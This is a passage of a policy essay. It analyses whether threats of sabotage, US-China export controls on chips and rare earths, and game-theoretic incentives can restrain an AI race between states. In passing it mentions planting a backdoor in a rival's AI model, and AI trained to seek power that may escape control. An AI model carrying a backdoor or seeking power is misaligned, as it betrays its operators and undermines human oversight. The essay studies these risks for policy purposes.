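The factors that kept doubtful nuclear threats effective are much weaker here. A racing state can test a threat of sabotage at little risk by continuing its work. If the threat is real, the state may lose some months of progress, and it can then reconsider. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think Beijing was bluffing even when it was not. MIRI suggests that a series of increasingly harsh attacks could help, since each one would demonstrate more resolve. But the saboteur would then have to demonstrate its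 resolve by attacking, and the threat was meant to make attacks unnecessary.

Delegating the decision to attack would be worse with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A government could give its cyber command standing permission to attack, or plant software in a rival's data centre that would activate when it detected automated research. Either would make the threat more believable. But no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion would confirm that the rival was making a bid for dominance, and a program that mistook a commercial project for such a bid would attack without human approval.

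Bluffing might work better. Delaney points out that China could secretly insert a backdoor into an American model, or just claim to have done so. American generals might then hesitate to rely on the model for anything important. Engineers would struggle to prove the claim false, because failing to find a backdoor doesn't show that none exists. In this rare case, a state might get some of the benefit of sabotage without risking an attack.

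### Deterring the saboteur

Fear of retaliation may deter a state from carrying out sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM, and suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

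The review's wording is vaguer than that. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. It did not name cyberattacks there, though a severe enough one could qualify. The Biden administration's 2022 review also referred to extreme circumstances, and said nuclear weapons served to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks. Both reviews promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their nonproliferation obligations, which doesn't cover China or Russia.

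A corrupted training run would hardly count as an extreme circumstance, but blacking out several American states to stop a few data centres might. A missile strike on one remote data centre falls somewhere in between, and a Chinese planner would have to guess how the policy applies to it.

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this vague threat deters cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it should also help deter China from sabotaging American AI by the harsher methods.

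The victim, however, would face the old nuclear puzzle of threatening a strike that its president would have every reason not to order. A nuclear strike on China would not restore a ruined American data centre, and it would bring nuclear weapons down on American cities. But Schelling's point applies to the victim's threats too, because the saboteur has to fear a war that starts without anyone ordering it. The victim would still have reason to respond in smaller ways. Sabotaging the saboteur's own AI could stop the saboteur from taking the lead, and answering the first attack might discourage a second.

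Suppose a saboteur's leaders think the danger has a 50 percent chance of causing them a loss of 100, and that sabotage has a 60 percent chance of preventing that loss. Sabotage is then worth 30 to them before they count its downsides. If a war would mean a loss of 1,000, they will accept at most a 3 percent risk of one. If covert sabotage carries a 0.5 percent risk of war, an open cyberattack 1 percent, cutting the project's power 2 percent and a missile strike 10 percent, they might try each of the first three in turn, for a total risk of about 3.5 percent, but they would never fire the missile. A target that understood this could put up with the milder attacks and keep racing.

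Something similar has happened in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reports that the American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects, but both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly. It says its author had not yet seen a run in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted development. He admits that the sample is limited, and players don't have to live with the consequences of a war. Still, premise 5 held in these games, at least for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, while premise 6 failed.

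### Whether stopping costs as much as being hit

A target might behave this way for the reason Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr gave in their objection. If it would lose its programme by stopping just as surely as through sabotage, it may as well race and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

The objection assumes that an attack destroys only the programme and that the state must give up everything to avoid one. In a simple example that relaxes both assumptions, winning the race is worth 100 to the state and a complete halt is worth 0. A partial halt, in which the state gives up fully automated research but keeps its ordinary AI industry, is worth 40. An attack has a 60 percent chance of ending the programme. Whether or not it succeeds, it may also lead to escalation that reduces the state's payoff by 50.

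| Chance that racing brings an attack | Value of racing if there is no escalation | Value of racing if escalation costs 50 | Partial halt | Complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85 | 72.5 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 70 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 55 | 17.5 | 40 | 0 |
| 100% | 40 | −10 | 40 | 0 |

Without escalation, the objection succeeds. Racing is always better than a complete halt, and it is better than a partial halt unless an attack is certain, in which case the two are equally good. With escalation, a partial halt becomes better than racing once the chance of attack passes about 55 percent, and a complete halt becomes better than racing above about 91 percent.

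But escalation hurts the saboteur too. Suppose both sides lose the same amount from it. The saboteur from the earlier example gains 30 from an attack, so it will attack only if the loss from escalation is less than 30. If the loss is 20, the saboteur attacks. A target that is sure of this expects only 20 from racing and prefers the partial halt. If the loss is 50, an attack would be a large enough threat to justify a complete halt, but the threat isn't credible because the saboteur would be worse off if it carried it out.

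In this example, a threat of sabotage can force a partial halt but not a complete one, which would require a loss of more than 40 from escalation. Leaders who were certain of the danger would gain 60 from the attack, so they could credibly demand a complete halt. The threat is weaker if the target values winning more. If the target valued winning at 200 instead of 100, it would keep racing unless it would lose more than 40 from escalation, and a saboteur who gained only 30 could not force even the partial halt.

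All of this assumes the target knows how its rival will behave. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, since a leader who doesn't expect sabotage has no reason to avoid it. The partial halt is also worth 40 only if the rival holds back. If the rival used the time to overtake, the target would have been better off racing. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree. He adds that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

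Leaders might also take less or more risk than the expected payoffs justify. MIRI suggests that cautious leaders might give up a race that was worth the risk on average, because they could not accept a high chance of losing so large an investment or starting a conflict. Fear of permanent defeat could make others gamble. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A president could also present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns, but hawks would call it surrender. Wildeford and Delaney warn that negotiating under a Chinese threat could look like giving in to blackmail, even if it was the wiser course.

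### Steering a rival towards safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could push a determined rival towards safer methods than fully automated research, which amounts to the partial halt in the table. This is the best answer to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, because a state that can keep most of what it wants by changing its methods isn't choosing between two equal losses.

A threat to sabotage only projects that use the risky method works only if the saboteur can tell the methods apart. Suppose escalation reduces the payoff by 20 and the saboteur attacks 80 percent of projects that use the risky method. Racing is then worth 36, so the safer method, worth 40, is slightly better. But if the saboteur also attacks 10 percent of the safer projects by mistake, the safer method is worth only 35.6, and racing becomes slightly better. Fully automated research is difficult to recognise from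 outside, so mistakes at that rate seem quite possible. Inspections would reduce them, and a state that had chosen the safer method would have a reason to let inspectors in.

A threat might also steer a rival towards methods that are harder to detect. Delaney remarks that if Washington expected sabotage and thought it would have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or not to race visibly. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and hardware, including ways of training models across many sites, will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. A government under threat would want these improvements sooner. Smaller, scattered projects would be harder to attack, but also harder for inspectors to find and no safer to run.

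*Against racing to AGI* also raises a concern about what states would train their AI to do while the threats of sabotage lasted. Each government would want systems that favoured its own side, watched its rivals and countered them by any means short of war. Such training could encourage AI to seek power, which would make it harder to control. The paper concedes that governments would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse a standoff would make the problem.

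## Threats over chips and minerals

Most of the threats in MAIM are still hypothetical, but the United States and China have already threatened each other over the supplies that AI depends on, and both have carried out some of those threats. Export bans are easier to study than sabotage because governments publish them with dates.

### What each side can withhold

An advanced chip passes through a long chain of companies, and at several points only one or two can do the work. According to *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026), two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, supply most chip-design software, the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced processors. The US government can regulate most of this chain because it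 claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and every modern chip depends on that technology at some stage.

China dominates the supply of raw materials. Rare earths are 17 metals with uses in strong magnets, lasers and jet engines. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that China mined 60 percent and refined 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024. China also makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a chip material, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American weapons need these metals too. For example, dysprosium protects electric motors in the F-35 fighter from heat, according to Chatham House's *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy* (2025).

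Losing chips would slow Chinese AI developers directly, while losing rare earths would mostly hurt American manufacturers of products such as cars and weapons. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that cutting off rare earths cannot directly affect the firms at the core of America's technological lead. They still call the situation "economic MAD" because neither country can soon end its dependence on the other. They think China is probably 5 to 10 years from making its own chip-design software or the best chipmaking machines, and the United States is at least five years from refining enough rare earths for itself.

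### The exchange of 2025

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described such controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". The second of these aims is denial rather than punishment.

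China responded in July 2023 with controls on minerals used to make chips, as Combs (2025) told a congressional commission. In December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip rules again, China banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The dispute then expanded to include tariffs. The table draws on Natalucci and Rebucci and on *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

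| Date in 2025 | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| 2 April | The United States announced a further 34% tariff on Chinese goods, for a total of 54% |
| 4 April | China matched the 34% and began to require export licences for seven rare earths |
| By 12 April | American tariffs reached 145% and Chinese tariffs 125% |
| 11 May | The United States agreed to cut its April tariff from 125% to 10% for 90 days |
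| Mid-May | After new American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped rare-earth exports entirely |
| Soon after | The United States restricted exports of chip design software and ethane |
| June | China promised rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls |
| 29 September | The United States extended its controls to affiliates of restricted companies |
| 9 October | China announced its widest rare-earth controls yet |
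| 30 October | Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea |

Combs explains why China imposed licensing on rare earth exports in April. China sells far more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt it more, and the licences offset that disadvantage.

The September measure, called the Affiliates Rule, covered any company at least half owned by a firm already on an American restricted list. According to *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025), it could affect tens of thousands of companies. China's Commerce Ministry warned of "necessary measures" and announced them ten days later. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod Rare Earth Export Controls*, China would control any product, anywhere in the world, in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the value. It would also control the use of its rare earths to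 make processors at 14 nanometres or below, which include the best AI chips.

Trump then threatened an additional 100 percent tariff but dropped it under the truce, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, along with its higher tariffs and measures against Chinese shipping. China suspended the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and promised to restrict fentanyl chemicals and to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year.

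The White House also overstated China's concessions when it claimed that China would in effect remove all its mineral controls since 2023. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) lists six suspended Chinese announcements, which appear to be only the October package. A year later, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements remained. A ban on exports to American military users also remained.

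### The truce in late 2026

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington issued its rule on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to these companies. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with some exemptions.

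China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Yet on 24 November it extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

It is too early to call the Chinese threat a bluff. Existing overseas data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval. If the rule took effect when it came out, that period ends in mid-February, after both Chinese suspensions expire, so Beijing could retaliate simply by letting them lapse. The Affiliates Rule works similarly. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* notes that it would "snap back" unless Washington extended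 the suspension. A threat that takes effect by default is more credible because nobody has to summon the resolve to carry it out.

### Deterrence, compellence or bargaining

If the threats deterred anyone, fear of the response should have stopped some government from imposing a restriction it wanted. If they worked as compellence, a government should have backed down under pressure and received little in return. In ordinary bargaining, both sides make concessions, and the deal may include goods unrelated to the dispute.

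Deterrence failed on 29 September 2025, when the United States issued the Affiliates Rule even though American officials had seen China cut off rare earths that spring. There is better evidence that deterrence worked after the truce, since CSIS found that the United States had effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China. But American officials may simply have been keeping their side of a deal. Whatever the reason for the pause, it did not prevent the rule of November 2026.

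The events of the spring look more like compellence. The United States cut its tariff from 125 percent to 10 percent while China kept its rare-earth licensing in place, and Bloomberg credits the Chinese controls with helping make Washington back down. Sharp falls in American shares, bonds and the dollar in April had also put pressure on Washington.

The events of the autumn look like a bargain reached through threats. China's controls may have forced Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, or Trump's 100 percent tariff may have forced Beijing to suspend its controls. Each side withdrew measures it had just introduced, and the bargain also included soybeans, which had nothing to do with chips. CSIS calls the measures of that spring "merely bargaining chips" and warns that trading away controls once described as vital to national security makes allies doubt the controls' purpose.

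American concessions are also not always Chinese successes. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent cut for the US government. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* attributes the decision mainly to economics and the wish to have Chinese AI run on American hardware. When Washington had earlier allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it.

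Internal records could settle whether fear of Chinese retaliation over minerals has held back American chip controls, if they showed officials shelving a rule for that reason. If the United States tightens its controls as soon as it can refine its own rare earths, that fear was probably holding it back before.

Natalucci and Rebucci test their theory of economic MAD with three predictions: both sides should retaliate on a comparable scale, both should stand down while keeping their legal powers, and companies should begin to mention Chinese restrictions as well as American ones in their earnings calls. All three came true. These results are good evidence against the older view that only Washington had leverage, but poor evidence for MAD, because under MAD neither side should have imposed restrictions at all. They support a weaker claim, that fear of the damage gives both sides a reason to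 stop before a complete break.

### How the damage differs from nuclear damage

Threats over chips and minerals meet several conditions of MAD that threats against AI projects do not. Everyone can read a new export rule and see who issued it. A country can also still retaliate after the other side acts first, since a chip ban does not damage China's refineries. But these threats failed to prevent export restrictions in 2025, which suggests that a visible attack and a known attacker are not enough for deterrence when the damage is bearable.

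A mineral ban takes time to hurt because the targets have stockpiles. War on the Rocks reports that the American government holds enough rare-earth oxides and alloys to sustain some defence manufacturing for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply. Bans also hurt the country that imposes them. The Chinese price of one important rare-earth product rose about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

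Suppose a new chip control is worth 20 units to the United States, and China threatens to respond by cutting off minerals for nine months. China would lose 2 units a month from the start, and the United States would lose 5 a month once its stockpiles ran out. With three months of stockpiles, the United States would lose 30, more than it gains from the control, so the threat deters. With six months of stockpiles, it would lose only 15, so the threat fails to deter, and China would lose more than the United States, 18, by carrying it out.

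A government can also restrict exports gradually. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan, and CSIS reports that in the first two months shipments of the controlled products fell by 43 percent and shipments of rare earths by 78 percent. China can tighten or relax the restrictions depending on how Japan reacts. The United States and China have repeatedly tested each other's trade threats and gone back to negotiating. Sabotage of AI projects would probably resemble this pattern more than nuclear war, at least while it stayed covert and limited.

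Cutting off supplies also weakens the threat of doing so again, because it pushes the other country to find alternatives. When Washington briefly cut off chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS says the urgency remained after the ban ended. In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, whereas the United States and China are both spending money to end their dependence on each other. If the estimates above are right, the United States might do so first, perhaps in the early 2030s, which would give China a reason to use its leverage before then. Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, argues that production spread across Asian countries has been a force for peace, so economic separation could itself be dangerous.

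### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's own chip threat is the "silicon shield", the claim that China will not invade because a war would stop production at TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) accepts that the factories would make a conflict more damaging but calls it an illusion to treat TSMC as the cornerstone of Taiwan's security. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future, despite TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona.

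McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed turning the shield into an explicit threat. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so the threat of defeat was losing its force. Taiwan should instead threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, while its allies evacuated the engineers and cut off chip exports to China. The aim was to make Taiwan "unwantable" without threatening a great-power war. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. (Germany never did, but it was also buying the ore, so the threat may not be what kept it out.)

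The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objects that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had chip factories and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the proposal, adds that the benefits of unification for Chinese leaders would be almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would give up for it. He also agrees with another critic, Eric Chan, that losing the factories would be minor compared with the other losses from a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy.

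McKinney and Harris anticipated the point about motives, and answer that Chinese leaders also care about growth and domestic stability and have tolerated the status quo for decades. They admit that no single punishment would be enough. Both sides can be partly right, because the threat matters only when the decision is close. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm from a war at 200, and losing the factories would add 10. The threat then changes their decision only if the gain they expect from taking Taiwan, plus the loss they expect from holding back, is between 200 and 210. Reassuring Beijing that Taiwan will not declare independence could do as much good if it reduced the expected loss from holding back by 10. McKinney and Harris recommend such reassurance too, though Cliff says it is already American policy.

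Carrying out the threat would do much of its damage to Taiwan itself. Yadav and Reason argue in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* that the threat has limited credibility because the government would have to wreck the country's most important industry just as it was losing a war. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable but could go off by mistake. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. The threat does harm even in peacetime, since Chinese officials already accuse Washington of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

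The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a better alternative to blowing up Taiwan's chip factories. The factories cannot run for long without American equipment and servicing, so the United States could disable them after an invasion by withholding both. This threat is more credible because nobody has to destroy anything, and Taiwan could recover if the occupation ended.

AI complicates the silicon shield, because Taiwan's chip factories also make the processors that American AI developers use. Chinese leaders who believed that an American superintelligence would leave them helpless might want to destroy the factories, which they could do with missiles, without invading. China would then lose the chips it buys from Taiwan, but American export controls reduce that loss by already denying it the best ones.

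## Restraint in the race between states and between firms

Even without the threat of sabotage, a government or company might hold back because it fears what its own project could do, because it trusts its rivals to hold back too, or because a court or its own staff would punish it for racing. If those motives were strong enough, nobody would need MAIM. Game theory gives an idea of how strong the fear would have to be. Several firms have also promised restraint and some have paused, so their record can be checked.

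### Three games a race can resemble

Suppose two states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If neither races, each expects a payoff of 50. If only one races, it expects 80 and the other 20. If both race, each expects 50, because neither gains on the other. But racing may cause a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, which would reduce each state's payoff by 200. The table shows each state's expected payoff after subtracting the expected loss from such a disaster, under three beliefs about that danger, with state A's payoff first.

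| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if one races | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster if both race | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Both hold back | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A races | 70, 10 | 70, 10 | 40, −20 |
| Only B races | 10, 70 | 10, 70 | −20, 40 |
| Both race | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other side does. Both therefore race and get 30, although both would have preferred 50.

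The game of Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In the AI version, each state wants to race only if the other doesn't, so it helps to commit early. A government that has already built the data centres may leave its rival to choose between giving way and sharing a disaster. Committing early is risky, though, because both states may do it.

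In the assurance game, which *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls the stag hunt, each state does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

The columns differ only in beliefs about danger. Leaving danger aside, racing always gains a state 30, so it is worth doing unless the state's own participation adds more than 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government might therefore join a race even if it thought its rival's project had a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, as long as joining raised that chance by only five points. But if one racer created a 20 percent risk and a second added another 20 points, neither would race, even if they had no trust in each other.

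### RAND's models of the race

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, applied it to the United States and China. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Their model has four quantities:

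- *A* is the value of developing AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second, which includes the benefits of adopting the other country's AGI.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the loss that both countries suffer if either accelerates, from misuse, uncontrolled AGI or conflict between great powers.

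If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance by 0.5 − *x*, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the race becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game above.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16.

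| | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With *c* at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, but with *c* at 30, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. If we read *c* as the chance of a disaster multiplied by a loss of 200, the switch comes at a perceived chance of 8 percent. If both governments raised their estimate of that chance from 5 percent to 15 percent, they would move from the first case to the second.

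Racing together remains an equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change alone) however terrible the disaster, because both countries are assumed to suffer the whole of *c* as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds nothing to the danger by joining in. A larger *c* only reduces how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. In this example, it must think the chance is above 16 ÷ *c*, which is 53 percent when *c* is 30 and 10 percent when *c* is 160.

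If a second racer did add danger, the result could change. Suppose the shared loss is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 34 by holding back and only 30 by joining in, so the game would be chicken. (Abraham and colleagues list conditions under which their own model would become chicken, but with their payoffs it can happen only if *c* is negative, meaning that reckless development does everyone good.)

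The model also assumes that one country is certain to develop AGI and that both countries see the same risks and rewards. The second assumption matters more, because a country that put *c* at 30 while its rival put it at 10 would expect the rival to accelerate, and so would accelerate too.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with a fixed chance in each that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. In the simplest version, where each country picks a pace and keeps to it, a higher chance of AGI per round strengthens whichever motive is already stronger, to accelerate or to hold back. With *c* at 10, mutual restraint is stable only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone when the chance of AGI is 10 percent, and at least 6 more when it is 50 percent. With *c* at 30, restraint is stable even if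 the baseline pace earns up to 1.6 less per round at a 10 percent chance, and up to 14 less at 50 percent.

Faster development usually brings in more money from customers, at least for a while, which makes restraint hard to sustain when AGI still seems far away. Countries could agree to restraint and punish any breach by accelerating permanently, but that works only if they can detect the breach, and automated research is hard to see from outside.

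RAND's later model is more pessimistic. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes intensifies competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology. This supports MAIM's premise 5, that states would sabotage each other, but not premise 6, because expecting sabotage doesn't make states in the model hold back.

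Repetition can help restraint in the first paper but makes matters worse in the second. Both papers find that shared danger could change the game.

### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. Advocates of a US race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper grants both assumptions and draws three consequences from them.

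If a project aimed to build an AI system able to overpower every army, a rival that understood the stakes might attack it before it was finished. The system would also be a catastrophe if its owner lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage would probably require extremely rapid progress, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up, and rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

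Only the last two dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, involve a state deterring itself, because the fear of attack depends on a rival's threat. Concentrated power endangers citizens and Congress, but it might appeal to a president who expects to hold it. Fear of losing control is therefore the part of the argument most likely to restrain a government by itself.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table matches this only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.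 *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is worth only 3, and the required chance is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman's 10 is only an illustration, and a government that expected to win the race safely would choose a different number.

They also give an example in which fear of losing control doesn't stop a state from building superintelligence. The United States is about to build one and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead, even though it takes the danger seriously. Stopping would become the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

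Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from civilian AI and not yet integrated into the economy, so inspectors could check for it without seeing much else. This was more reasonable to expect in 2024 than it is today, because the largest companies now sell the same models they use for AI research.

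Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out how bad losing control would have to look before a pause served a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of disaster, while one that pauses runs none but is less likely to win. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched rivals, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

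- If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint pause is stable, but neither state would pause alone.
- Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

If the winner's advantage were only 70 percent as large, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction is likely to estimate the harm above all of these figures, while someone who imagines a costly accident will estimate it below the lowest.

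An unequal race can turn out worse for the cautious side. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the harm is twice the benefit. The leader would then do better to pause, even though this cuts its chance of winning to 62 percent. The other state would race, because that raises its own chance from 12 to 38 percent. This is a problem for the strategy that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024, in which the United States would build up a lead and use part of it for safety. If the United States used its lead to slow down, China would have a reason to speed up.

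The model gives less support for a moratorium than it appears to, because a state that pauses can still develop superintelligence and collect the whole prize without any risk. That is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a halt. Two of the paper's seven contributors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked.

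### Fear works only on believers

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) warns that the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI. It predicts that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence will dismiss the idea as science fiction. This makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes policymakers underestimate the danger of losing control.

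Leaders have little reason to race for superintelligence if they dismiss it entirely, and they have reasons to hesitate if they believe it is both powerful and dangerous. The most dangerous belief is that superintelligence will decide who rules the world and that one's own engineers will keep it obedient. This belief is common because developers sell the technology on its power, and armed forces want to buy that power.

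Even someone who believes AI is dangerous may accept the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Experts also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

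Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which gain from it, and that the US government has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If they are right, the United States could hold back at little immediate risk, and the main danger is that its own racing will persuade China to start. But China might have a secret project, and even a country content to follow closely would gain if the leader stopped.

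They recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, whatever happens to the rest of an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so this kind of help requires little trust.

But sharing research could also encourage states to race. If it reduced *c* in the RAND example from 30 to 10, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma again, because racing would no longer be frightening enough to deter them. If the states would have raced anyway, each would get 50 instead of 30, but if they would have held back, they would now race and each get 50 instead of 60. Sharing is still the better policy if a race is more likely than restraint, as now seems to be the case.

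### What firms can threaten

Companies build the most advanced AI and make most of the decisions about it, but Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. Companies have no armies and nothing like a second strike, they face several rivals at once, and they answer to investors, employees and courts.

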